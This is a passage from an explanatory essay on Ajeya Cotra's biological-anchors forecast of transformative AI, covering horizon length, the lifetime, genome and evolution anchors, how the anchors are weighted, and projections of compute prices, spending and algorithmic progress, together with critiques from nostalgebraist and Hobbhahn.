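Chinchilla said nothing about H, because language models get feedback on every token. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied it in models that learn from rewards for their actions. When a reward arrives long after an action, the training procedure can't tell which of the actions in between earned it. It credits them all, which adds noise to each update. The authors show that, under simplifying assumptions, this noise grows in proportion to the horizon. Averaging out twice as much noise takes twice as much data, so the number of steps needed should be roughly

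a + b × h,

where h is the horizon in steps and a and b depend on the model and the target level of performance.

To test this, they had networks of different sizes label handwritten digits. The networks received their reward immediately, but the researchers made the training procedure credit earlier actions too, over horizons of 1 to 256 steps. The number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed the predicted straight line, though less well at short horizons and for larger models. At very short horizons, the number fell as the horizon grew, and the researchers suspect that poorly chosen training settings caused this.

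The result broadly supports Cotra's use of H as a multiplier. Once the horizon is long enough for the second term to dominate, doubling the horizon doubles the training required, without much change to how the requirement grows with model size. At short horizons, the constant a dominates, and lengthening the horizon adds little to the training required. However, the experiment differs greatly from a year-long task, because each digit was independent of everything the network had done before, so the network had no need to explore or plan.

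Hilton and colleagues also found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits. They think a difference in horizon is a plausible explanation, but they didn't isolate it from other differences between the tasks. Their estimates of how data should grow with model size, converted into Cotra's terms, give values of α from about 0.25 to 1.5. They warn against taking these measurements literally and leave open whether careful experiments would give a value of 1 for every task, as with language.

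The same experiments bear on Cotra's premise that standard training is much less efficient than human learning. For Dota 2, the paper crudely estimates that even an infinitely large version of its network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person to reach the same level. It predicts a smaller gap for models that have already learned useful concepts from other data, since the networks in the experiments started from nothing.

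Researchers still can't predict the compute needed for reinforcement learning nearly as well as the compute needed for training on text. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, write that the field has yet to find a guiding principle for predictable scaling. Their scaling laws for two game environments gave accurate predictions for training runs up to 100 times larger, but a brain-sized model would require extrapolating much further.

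Epoch AI's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that H is too hard to measure to be useful in precise forecasts. Fitting scaling laws to a task takes careful and expensive experiments, and even leading laboratories have made mistakes with them. Guessing H from the nature of the task probably gives too high a figure. Someone learning to run a company, for example, gets plenty of useful feedback within days, even if the final results take years. The paper suggests keeping a broad range like Cotra's but leaning towards its short end, since developers have repeatedly found ways to turn long-horizon tasks into short-horizon training.

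### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a well-known measure with a confusingly similar name. Its "time horizon" is the time a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay from October 2025, even calls it "horizon length".

METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, whereas H describes the feedback a model gets during training, and the two can differ greatly. A model trained only to predict the next word has a very short H, but it may still be able to write a program that would take a person an hour. METR (2026) also warn against reading the time horizon as the length of time an AI system can work on its own. It measures how much human labour the system can replace, and the system may finish the work much faster than a person would.

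In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR estimated that the 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers its current tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours. These estimates are rough, and METR (2026) reported in March 2026 that most reasonable changes to the statistical model would lower the recent 50% estimates, though generally within the very wide margins of error.

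This progress is indirect evidence about H. With Cotra's central values, training a network of GPT-3's size entirely on data points 320 minutes long would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and training one a tenth that size would still take about 3 × 10²⁷. GPT-3 itself took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, estimated as six times parameters times tokens. If the largest training runs had grown from there by a factor of 3.6 a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten reports for compute, they would have reached only about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. So either the average horizon in training is much shorter than the tasks these models can complete, or the formula greatly overstates the compute that long horizons require.

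The first explanation fits how developers train these systems. They use some long-horizon feedback, as in the setting *Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes, where a language model takes a series of actions and receives a single reward at the end for success or failure. But this stage comes after training on a vast amount of text, with feedback on every token. If one data point in a thousand lasts an hour and the rest last a second, the average horizon is under five seconds, well inside Cotra's short variant.

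Results on METR's tasks don't rule out the long variant. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and the human completion times come from people who already have the relevant skills. Cotra's argument for long horizons was about learning unfamiliar skills over months, which these tasks barely test. She expected developers to get better at shortening horizons, and thought they were more likely to bring H down to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. They appear to have done so for software work by 2026.

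## What do the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors add?

The neural network anchors put the median training requirement between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon length. Cotra also investigated lifetime, genome and evolution anchors, but only briefly. Each assumes a different way of producing a mind like a human adult's. If researchers could write down the algorithm by which an infant learns, training might take about as much computation as one childhood. If they had to search for that algorithm but could search efficiently, the size of the human genome suggests how large the search would be. If they had no better method than natural selection, they might have to repeat the computation performed by evolution since the first neurons.

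The starting figures for a lifetime and for evolution are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Epoch AI illustrate the difference with a drawing of the tree of life, on which the evolution anchor covers every branch with neurons. The lifetime anchor covers only 32 years in the life of one of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, and is far too small to see on the drawing.

### One lifetime of learning

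The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's processing rate by the time it takes to grow up:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

The lifetime anchor estimates training compute from the computation a human brain performs between birth and peak productivity, which Cotra takes to be about 32 years, or a billion seconds. The total is about 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. At the 2020 price of roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that much compute would have cost about $10 million.

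Cotra doubted that the methods of 2020 could learn as efficiently as a child. Even on the assumption that this is the right anchor, she multiplied the figure by a thousand, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary. She had several reasons for a large adjustment:

- AI models already needed far more experience than a person gets: about 100 lifetimes of reading for GPT-3, 200 lifetimes of play for OpenAI's Dota 2 model and 10,000 for AlphaStar.
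- Christiano had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. Human products typically took 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more energy to run, but 3 to 5 orders more to manufacture. Cotra thought training was more like manufacturing.
- Babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and physical objects, which developers would have to build in or train.
- Any inefficiency in the model's size counts roughly twice, because it also raises the data requirement.

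This gives a median of 10²⁷ FLOP, with a long tail of higher values. Cotra then lowered the probability of compute requirements that companies could already afford, raising the median to about 10²⁸.

That is still hard to reconcile with the neural network anchors. With Cotra's central values and a horizon of one second, her formula gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 650 times as much. She saw two ways the lifetime anchor could still turn out right. First, a much smaller model might be enough, running on 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, with about as many parameters and a horizon of 1 to 10 seconds. Her formula then gives between 10²³ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But 10¹² is her figure for a mouse's brain, and she thought it quite unlikely that human designs would be so much more efficient than natural ones. Second, a large model might learn from far less data than past trends imply, but she knew of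 no plausible way to achieve that within a few years.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, has argued that the lifetime anchor deserves much more weight. In his view, large parts of the brain, including the cortex, start out knowing almost nothing and learn during a person's life with a fairly general algorithm. Evolution found this algorithm and the drives that steer it, but he thinks programmers could design their own version by hand, as they have with other learning algorithms. Only the learning within a lifetime would then need a large training run.

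Cotra told Filan that she had heard similar arguments and found them unconvincing. In one version, a model that learned everything a person learns, in the right order, would pick up the basics quickly and then learn by methods more efficient than standard training. She objected that researchers had trained many models on many tasks, and the models had always needed more experience than people. She added that even if people learn almost everything they know after birth, the lifetime anchor could still be wrong, because evolution may have mostly optimized how efficiently humans learn, and the resulting algorithm may be very hard to find.

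Part of this disagreement is about timing. Cotra's training requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020 and about two to five years of further work. Someone who expects a brain-like learning algorithm in 2035 could accept a low weight for the lifetime anchor in 2020 and still think her forecast is too late. Evidence from existing models supports her low weight for 2020 but can't show how long a brain-like algorithm will take to find.

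### Searching for a genome

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, or 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. The genome anchor keeps Cotra's central processing rate of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but gives the model only one parameter for each of those bytes. It also assumes a horizon of between 1 and 32 years, in line with the length of a generation. With a horizon of five years, her formula gives

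10¹⁶ × (1.6 × 10⁸) × 1,700 × (7.5 × 10⁸)^0.8 ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

Cotra reports a median of 3 × 10³³, ten times lower than the result from central values. Her neural network medians are also lower than the results from central values, most by a similar factor.

This anchor rests on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, a much smaller space than that of all possible brains. Researchers might be able to search a space of that size too, and more efficiently. Epoch AI note that researchers could use gradients, which show how to adjust each parameter during training, whereas evolution had to rely on trial and error.

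Read literally, the genome anchor requires a very unusual model, in which each parameter accounts for about 13 million operations per subjective second, compared with about 30 in Cotra's central neural network. Cotra was quite sceptical that researchers could design one quickly. If so few parameters could control so much computation in an ordinary task, developers would probably have done it already to save on training. Researchers might first have to understand how the genome directs the brain's development, or invent something equally effective. Even then, nobody knew whether gradient methods could search the space of such models. She told Filan that the nearest existing technique, using one search process to design another network's architecture, didn't seem to have worked very well. Astral Codex Ten adds that researchers would have to let each candidate grow into a brain before testing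 it, and they have much less time than evolution had.

The same essay objects that genome size is a poor guide to ability. The Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than a human's, and much of the human genome concerns organs such as the kidneys. But if only a tenth of the genome were relevant to the brain, the model would need a tenth as many parameters and about a sixth as much data, and the estimate would fall by less than one order of magnitude.

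Cotra found a looser reading more plausible. Developers would train an ordinary neural network, mostly on short tasks, and the size of the genome would indicate how many long-horizon data points they had to add. She tested this with her earlier example of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as a person. Mice and humans have genomes of nearly the same size. If matching an animal's learning ability takes one data point per byte of its genome, and each data point lasts an hour, then training a model between a bee and a mouse in size would have cost less than $3 million in 2020. Researchers had made various attempts at this kind of learning without producing such a model, which she considered substantial evidence against the anchor.

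However, the test uses only one data point per parameter, while the anchor's formula implies about 29. At that rate the cost rises to nearly $80 million, and it is much less surprising that nobody had paid it.

The genome anchor doesn't change the overall forecast much. Its median is within about a factor of ten of that of the medium-horizon neural network anchor, so it mostly adds probability where there was already a good deal.

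### Repeating evolution's search

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimates how much computation all animal brains have performed since neurons first appeared. She puts that period at roughly 600 million years, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. Elsewhere she gives a billion years or slightly more, which would change the result by less than a factor of four.

Most of the animals alive at any time are tiny. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are nematodes, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. That species has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra credits each nematode with 10,000 FLOP/s. Together, 10²¹ nematodes perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Today's 7 billion people perform nearly as much, about 7 × 10²⁴, but there were far fewer people for most of human history and none before that. She therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode:

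10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

(*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, gives 10⁴⁵ for this anchor. The figure in Cotra's draft is 10⁴¹.)

Cotra believed that developers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways. Animal populations are as large as their habitats can support, which is probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, and an artificial environment could select for intelligence more directly. But she left the median at 10⁴¹, partly because her estimate might have been too low. It leaves out the precursors of neurons, for example, and simulating the simplest animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. A large reduction would also have put this anchor below the long-horizon neural network's 10³⁸, which makes little sense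 because this anchor assumes a less efficient search method.

#### The cost of the environment

Sempere (2022) argues in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the evolution anchor's estimate is too low because it covers the neurons of evolving animals but not the complex environment they lived in. He doesn't know how large the error is, but thinks it could be many orders of magnitude.

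In her discussion of horizon length, Cotra expects an environment to take much less computation than the model acting in it. That is reasonable for a brain-sized model playing a video game, but much less so for the evolution anchor, because nearly all of the anchor's computation belongs to animals with very small brains. Suppose that simulating a worm's body and the soil around it took 10⁷ FLOP/s. That is a hundred-millionth of what the human brain performs, but a thousand times what the worm's nervous system performs, and the anchor would rise to 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Developers could simulate a cruder world, but nobody knows how crude it could be and still produce intelligence.

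The compute needed to simulate the environment is also the first item in a list of critiques in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. The article proposes a different upper bound based on thermodynamics, and gives reasons to be sceptical of both its own results and the whole framework.

#### Selection effects

Evolution may also have produced human-level intelligence by luck. Any species able to ask how hard intelligence was to evolve will find that it evolved on their planet, however rare it is elsewhere. If a repeat of the last 600 million years would produce human-level minds only once in a thousand attempts, the expected compute would be a thousand times higher, or 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

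In their 2012 paper *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom looked for evidence that luck of this kind can't easily explain, such as abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses and crows can both solve problems, though their ancestors separated from those of humans hundreds of millions of years ago. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the argument from evolution still holds in a weaker form. How much weaker depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

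The problem is smaller for Cotra's estimate than for a claim about life in general, because she starts from the first neurons, so it doesn't matter whether the origin of life was a fluke. But human-level reasoning seems to have evolved only once, and octopuses and crows are weak evidence of how likely that step was.

#### How much of evolution to repeat

The figure would be much lower if developers could start from something more advanced than a worm. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives rough ranges for several shorter searches:

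- 1,000 generations of 10,000 individuals, comparable to recent human history, would take 10³¹ to 10³⁵ FLOP.
- 100,000 generations of a million individuals, comparable to the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, would take 10³⁵ to 10³⁹ FLOP.
- A million generations of a billion individuals, comparable to the evolution of mammals, would take 10³⁹ to 10⁴³ FLOP.

The low end of each range equals the number of individuals who ever live multiplied by 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation in one human lifetime. According to the essay, AI companies will probably find procedures much more efficient than repeating the whole evolution of mammals.

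Astral Codex Ten calls evolution's total computation irrelevant "except as an extreme upper bound", because it includes the evolution of animals, such as Australia's marsupials, that presumably weren't necessary for human intelligence. It also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejects the biological anchors method. If he had to choose an anchor for training, he would place it between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from each experience.

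The evolution anchor is a very weak prediction of how much computation training will take. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolutionary history. Cotra notes that if researchers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny jellyfish-like creatures. The anchor's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP is more useful as an upper bound, though training could require more, because simulating the environment also takes computation and evolution may have been lucky.

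### Combining the anchors

Cotra combined the six anchors by giving each a weight, her probability that the smallest workable training run would need roughly the amount of computation that the anchor implies. The run doesn't have to resemble the scenario behind the anchor. A requirement near 10⁴¹ FLOP would count towards the evolution anchor even if developers met it by training a very large neural network, without simulating any animals.

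| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10³¹ | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10³⁸ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% | 100% |

These figures come from Cotra's draft. Epoch AI's summary gives the short-horizon network 15% and the long-horizon network 20%.

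Cotra first estimated about a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation or less would be enough, and about an 80% chance for the long-horizon network's amount or less. She considered the long-horizon estimate a cautious default because it assumes that developers find no shortcut for teaching long-term skills. It could still be too low if training methods got stuck on poor solutions, or if the brain performs much more computation than she thought. She could see how someone might lower the 80% to a third, but not much further. After she weighted the anchors that require less computation, 15% remained for the long-horizon network and 10% for evolution.

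The final 10% covers requirements higher than any anchor suggests. Cotra thought 25% would also be defensible but couldn't see a case for 50% or more. Besides the comparison with AlphaStar, she argued that 10⁴¹ FLOP is so far beyond any existing training run that even experts couldn't be confident about what it would fail to achieve. By her formula, that would be enough to train a model a hundred times larger than her central one on data points lasting about six weeks each. Most researchers who doubt that machine learning can lead to transformative AI have never considered training on that scale.

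### The revision against cheap requirements

Before combining the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability of low compute requirements. She reasoned that if a company could have trained a transformative model for a few million dollars in 2020, one probably would have done so already, or would at least have built something with a massive economic impact. She set the probability of any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP to roughly zero and left the probabilities of requirements above 10²⁷ unchanged. In between, the cut shrinks steadily with each order of magnitude, so a requirement of 10²⁵ keeps about half its original probability. She told Filan that she had trouble believing that a $1 million training run would be enough and nobody had tried it, but that she could infer nothing from the lack of a $30 billion attempt.

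This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon network's, but less than 5% from any other anchor. It was also one of Cotra's reasons for giving the lifetime anchor so little weight. If that anchor were right, AI's contribution to the economy could jump from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions in a very short time. World growth would go from about 3% to 30%, skipping the levels in between. She would have expected investors to value AI companies much more highly if such a jump were close, though she didn't think markets were always efficient or progress always smooth.

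People who expected transformative AI within about five years told her she had too much faith in markets. She accepted that the revision comes close to ruling out their view in advance. Her own definition of the requirement partly supports their complaint, because it allows researchers a few years to work out how to train the model. A cheap training run that depended on two more years of research could not have happened by 2020, however much money companies had. The revision is much more convincing for models that companies already knew how to build.

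### What the weights change

Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise and had drawn nearly all the criticism. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor's compute would be enough, while others thought transformative AI would need at least as much as the evolution anchor. Few wanted to move an anchor by orders of magnitude.

She also described a hypothetical puzzle game in which good players need an hour to solve a level and get no feedback until they have solved it. If developers trained a model to play it with much less computation than an hour-long horizon implies, she would move a lot of probability to the short-horizon anchor.

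As a check, Cotra gave all the anchors equal weight, which hardly changed the median or the probability of transformative AI within 30 years. Keeping only the three neural network anchors, weighted equally, gave similar results. The table shows that the median is so stable because the running total passes 50% at the medium-horizon network both with her own weights and with equal ones. If each of the six anchors gets 15%, with 10% still in reserve, the total is 45% at the genome anchor and 60% at the medium-horizon network.

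An Astral Codex Ten essay tried a similar change, dropping the genome anchor and giving the other five 20% each. It also changed Cotra's assumptions about spending, economic growth, hardware prices and algorithms. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes make the date earlier and others make it later, so the overall shift is a poor measure of the effect of the weights alone.

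Near-term probabilities are much more sensitive to the weights. Cotra told Filan that weighting the anchors equally gave quite different probabilities for the next five and ten years. Equal weighting triples the lifetime anchor's share from 5% to 15%, and that anchor holds most of the probability for training runs that companies could soon afford. Open Philanthropy cared most about these early dates, and how likely they are depends heavily on whether Cotra was right to give the lifetime anchor only 5%.

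## How does the report turn a compute requirement into dates?

Cotra's distribution for the 2020 training requirement covers about 18 orders of magnitude, from 10²³ FLOP to 10⁴¹ and beyond. To turn it into dates, she projected compute prices, spending and algorithmic progress. The projections start in 2025, because she expected spending to grow unusually fast until then and slow down afterward, and they run to 2100. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts on hardware and AI forecasts, describes each projection as a logistic curve, in which progress continues at a steady exponential rate for a while and then levels off at a ceiling.

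### The price of compute

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. She based this on renting an Nvidia V100 chip for about $1 an hour and assumed that training uses a third of the chip's top speed. She projected that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Without that limit, the price would fall by more than nine orders of magnitude by 2100, so the limit greatly affects projected prices late in the century.

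The halving time of 2.5 years is a compromise between a recent slow trend and an older, faster one. Prices had recently been halving only every three to four years, probably because of diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change in the type of hardware, and Cotra didn't think the slow decade from 2008 to 2018 should determine the forecast for a period several times as long. She also heard from a technical adviser that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a large improvement on the V100.

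As a check, she listed improvements that could make compute about 144 times cheaper over 20 years:

- More efficient transistors could give a factor of 3.
- Chips designed for deep learning could give a factor of 6. About 3 of this would come from spending less on moving data around, which made up 70% to 80% of the cost of a chip, and about 2 from using less precise numbers.
- If chips improved more slowly, manufacturers could spread their research costs over more sales, for a factor of 2, and buyers could spread the purchase price over more years of use, for another 2.
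- Larger production runs and further specialisation could give a final factor of 2.

A 144-fold improvement in 20 years means that the price of computation halves every 2.8 years, slightly slower than she projected. The last three factors don't depend on faster chips, so prices could keep falling for a while even if chip performance stalled. After about 2040, her forecast relied on more speculative technologies, such as computing with light, and she found it "substantially more murky". She considered the hardware forecasts the most likely of her estimates to be knowably mistaken, because she had not read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts or interviewed hardware experts on the question.

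### Spending on one training run

The most expensive training run in a published paper was AlphaStar's, at about $1 million. Cotra guessed that companies had already spent $2 million to $8 million on unreleased models, and expected the largest run to cost $1 billion by 2025. To reach that, spending would have to double about every six months, which matched her understanding of the recent pace. She thought companies would pay a few hundred million dollars for a run with only promising research results to show for it.

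For the years after 2025, she asked what a company would pay for a training run it believed could produce a transformative model. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, and their market values were around ten times as large. She thought such a company could borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion, and so could put hundreds of billions into a project by 2040. Salaries, data and smaller experiments might make the whole project cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run, so about $100 billion was left for that run.

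Growth from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 means doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra rounds this to two years, while Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists 2.5 years as the value in the model.

Cotra capped spending on one training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. She based the cap on two American government projects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Because transformative AI would be worth more, she allowed for a project costing 1% of GDP every year for five years. If the final training run accounts for a fifth of the project's total cost, it can cost 1% of one year's GDP. For the United States, that was about $210 billion in 2020 and would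 be about $500 billion in 2050.

### Better algorithms

Cotra's main source on algorithms was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained six image classifiers from between 2012 and 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the 2012 model that helped start the deep learning boom. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across the six models, the computation required halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also reported that commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its running time about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, on fixed hardware. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, by Christiano's reading.

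Cotra assumed that the compute requirement for transformative AI would halve every two to three years, a slower rate than for image classification. Researchers can work directly on reducing the compute needed to classify images, because they have a simple benchmark to test against. They couldn't do this for a transformative model, since none existed, so its compute requirement would fall only as a side effect of progress on other tasks. Halving the total might also take separate advances in language, vision and movement.

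She set a different rate and ceiling for each anchor, and the ceilings range from one to five orders of magnitude. If the lifetime anchor is right, for example, the compute requirement is already low, so better algorithms have less room to reduce it. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in adjusting the measured rates, and had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

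### From a requirement to a year

Affordable compute, A(Y), is the leading project's spending on one run, S(Y), multiplied by the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, D(Y). The condition for affording a 2020 requirement of R therefore becomes

R ÷ g(Y) ≤ S(Y) × D(Y),

with g(Y) again standing for the gain from better algorithms.

Suppose the requirement is 10³⁴ FLOP, which is between the medians of the genome and medium-horizon neural network anchors. At 2020 prices, this would cost 10¹⁷ dollars, over a thousand times the world's yearly economic output. For simplicity, suppose also that prices and requirements both halve every 2.5 years from 2020, and that spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years.

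| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | $4 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10³² |
| 2035 | $16 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $64 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | $194 billion | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10³¹ | 1.3 × 10³¹ |

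In 2025, the requirement is about six million times the compute the project can afford. Three doublings every 2.5 years shrink that gap by a factor of 8, or about 2.3 per year, so it closes in 2044. Spending is then still below 1% of American GDP, so the cap hasn't yet limited it.

The next case changes only the assumption about algorithms. The requirement now halves every 16 months from 2020, the rate Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers. By 2039 it has fallen to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the project can buy 9 × 10²⁹, so the date moves five years earlier.

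The same calculation, with the original growth rates and the cap on spending, gives a year for each anchor. The medians here are the ones that Epoch AI list, which differ from those in Cotra's draft by up to a factor of ten:

| Anchor | Median FLOP | First affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2028 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10³² | 2039 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 2042 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2046 |
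| Long-horizon neural network | 10³⁷ | 2055 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | After 2100 |

These dates are somewhat earlier than those from Cotra's full model, where the logistic curves begin to slow well before they reach their ceilings. In a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander was uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050 despite their very different compute requirements. Much of this is due to fast growth in effective compute, which increases tenfold every 2.8 years until spending reaches its cap. As a result, the five orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon networks add only about 16 years to the date.

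The ceilings keep the evolution anchor unaffordable. In 2100, 1% of American GDP would be about $2.2 trillion at Cotra's growth rate, and a dollar would buy at most 10²³ FLOP. Even if algorithms had improved by the full five orders of magnitude, that money would buy the equivalent of only about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Karnofsky wrote that, at the report's growth rates, the high end of what might be necessary would probably become affordable this century. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* cites this as an example of an inaccurate conclusion drawn from the report. On these figures, Karnofsky is right about the long-horizon network, but the evolution anchor's median is still slightly too expensive in 2100.

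### The report's probabilities

Cotra applied this comparison to her whole distribution of requirements. According to Epoch AI, the resulting probability that a transformative model is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052.

These figures fit the weights she gave the anchors. By 2030, affordable compute has passed the lifetime anchor's median but not the short-horizon network's, so most of the 8% comes from the lifetime anchor's 5% and the lower end of the short-horizon range. By 2100, the requirements still unaffordable are mainly the upper part of the evolution anchor and the 10% she reserved for requirements higher than any anchor suggests.

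Cotra also tested how far reasonable changes to the inputs could move the median date. She considered 2040 the earliest plausible median and 2080 the latest. Some individual changes have small effects. For example, lowering the cost of the largest training run in 2025 from $1 billion to her conservative figure of $300 million would delay the date in the worked example by only about a year and a half.

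### Why the early and late figures need adjusting

Cotra thought the forecasting model overstated the probability of transformative AI in the near term and understated it later on. She didn't expect a lack of data or training environments to delay projects for long, but she noted that working out the details of any plan to train a transformative model tends to reveal new problems. For example, the trained model might be unreliable, or the scaling laws might break down. Regulation, a global catastrophe or a collapse in funding could also stall research.

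Over several decades, researchers have more time to solve these problems and to find cheaper approaches than training one large model with 2020 methods. The ceilings also make the later figures too low if progress slows but never stops.

Cotra guessed, without calculating it, that the two sets of considerations roughly cancelled out around the median, so she rounded 2052 to 2050 and used that as her median for transformative AI. The adjustment matters most for dates like 2030 and 2036, where her reasoning implies that the model's probabilities are too high. That reasoning assumes there is too little time to find methods that need less compute, and faster algorithmic progress would weaken this assumption.

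### Which inputs matter most

Cotra's anchors spread 90% of the probability over about 18 orders of magnitude of compute, or about 5 percentage points per order of magnitude. Since effective compute grows by about 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, the probability should rise by about 2 points a year. In the full model it rises at almost the same rate, by 39 points over the 20 years from 2030 to 2050.

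This means that modest errors in the requirement have fairly little effect on the forecast. If the requirement is ten times higher than expected, the date moves back by less than three years. Errors in growth rates build up over time. If effective compute grew by half as many orders of magnitude each year after 2025, it would take about 38 years to reach the requirement in the worked example, instead of 19. The requirement would have to be about six million times higher to cause the same delay, even without the cap on spending.

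*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute needed is the hard part of the exercise, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. That estimate does have the widest range of any part. At Cotra's growth rates, a forecaster confident in the lifetime anchor and one confident in the evolution anchor will give dates more than 70 years apart. But once a forecaster spreads probability over all the anchors, the growth rates strongly influence the median date.

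#### nostalgebraist on Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model adds little to the assumption that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years, but people often use the name for any steady improvement in computing hardware. If compute keeps getting cheaper, somebody will eventually be able to afford almost any training run, even one that repeats evolution.

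nostalgebraist changed the hardware forecast and left the rest of the model alone. With Cotra's forecast, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 is 78%. If compute becomes only about 900 times cheaper, the probability is 52%. If compute never gets cheaper than in 2020, the probability is 34%, which comes from spending and algorithms alone.

In his 2026 retrospective, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied that continued hardware progress is only one of many background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth first. He argued that, given those assumptions, the model is still useful for calculating when transformative AI becomes affordable. He also pointed out that nostalgebraist had warned, almost as an aside, against trusting the forecast of algorithmic progress. He thought this warning was more important than nostalgebraist's main argument, because algorithms went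 on to improve much faster than Cotra had assumed.

nostalgebraist's figures support the criticism for 2100, since more than half of the 78% depends on hardware improving after 2020. A meteor strike is a poor comparison, because a slowdown in chip progress is far more likely and Cotra had to choose a number for it. The criticism is weaker for the next few decades. By 2036, the price of compute in her projection has fallen only about 84-fold, less than two of the six orders of magnitude she allowed, so the eventual ceiling hardly matters. A complete halt in 2020 would still have made a difference. Effective compute in 2036 would have been no higher than the original projection gives for about 2031, and the probability would have been about 10% instead of 18%.

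#### Hobbhahn on fixed growth rates

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the model's output was overconfident. Cotra gave the training requirement a wide probability distribution but used single values for inputs such as the halving time of compute prices. The model therefore gives one exact number for the affordable compute in any year, even 2090. Hobbhahn thought these inputs should also be distributions, and that they should change over time.

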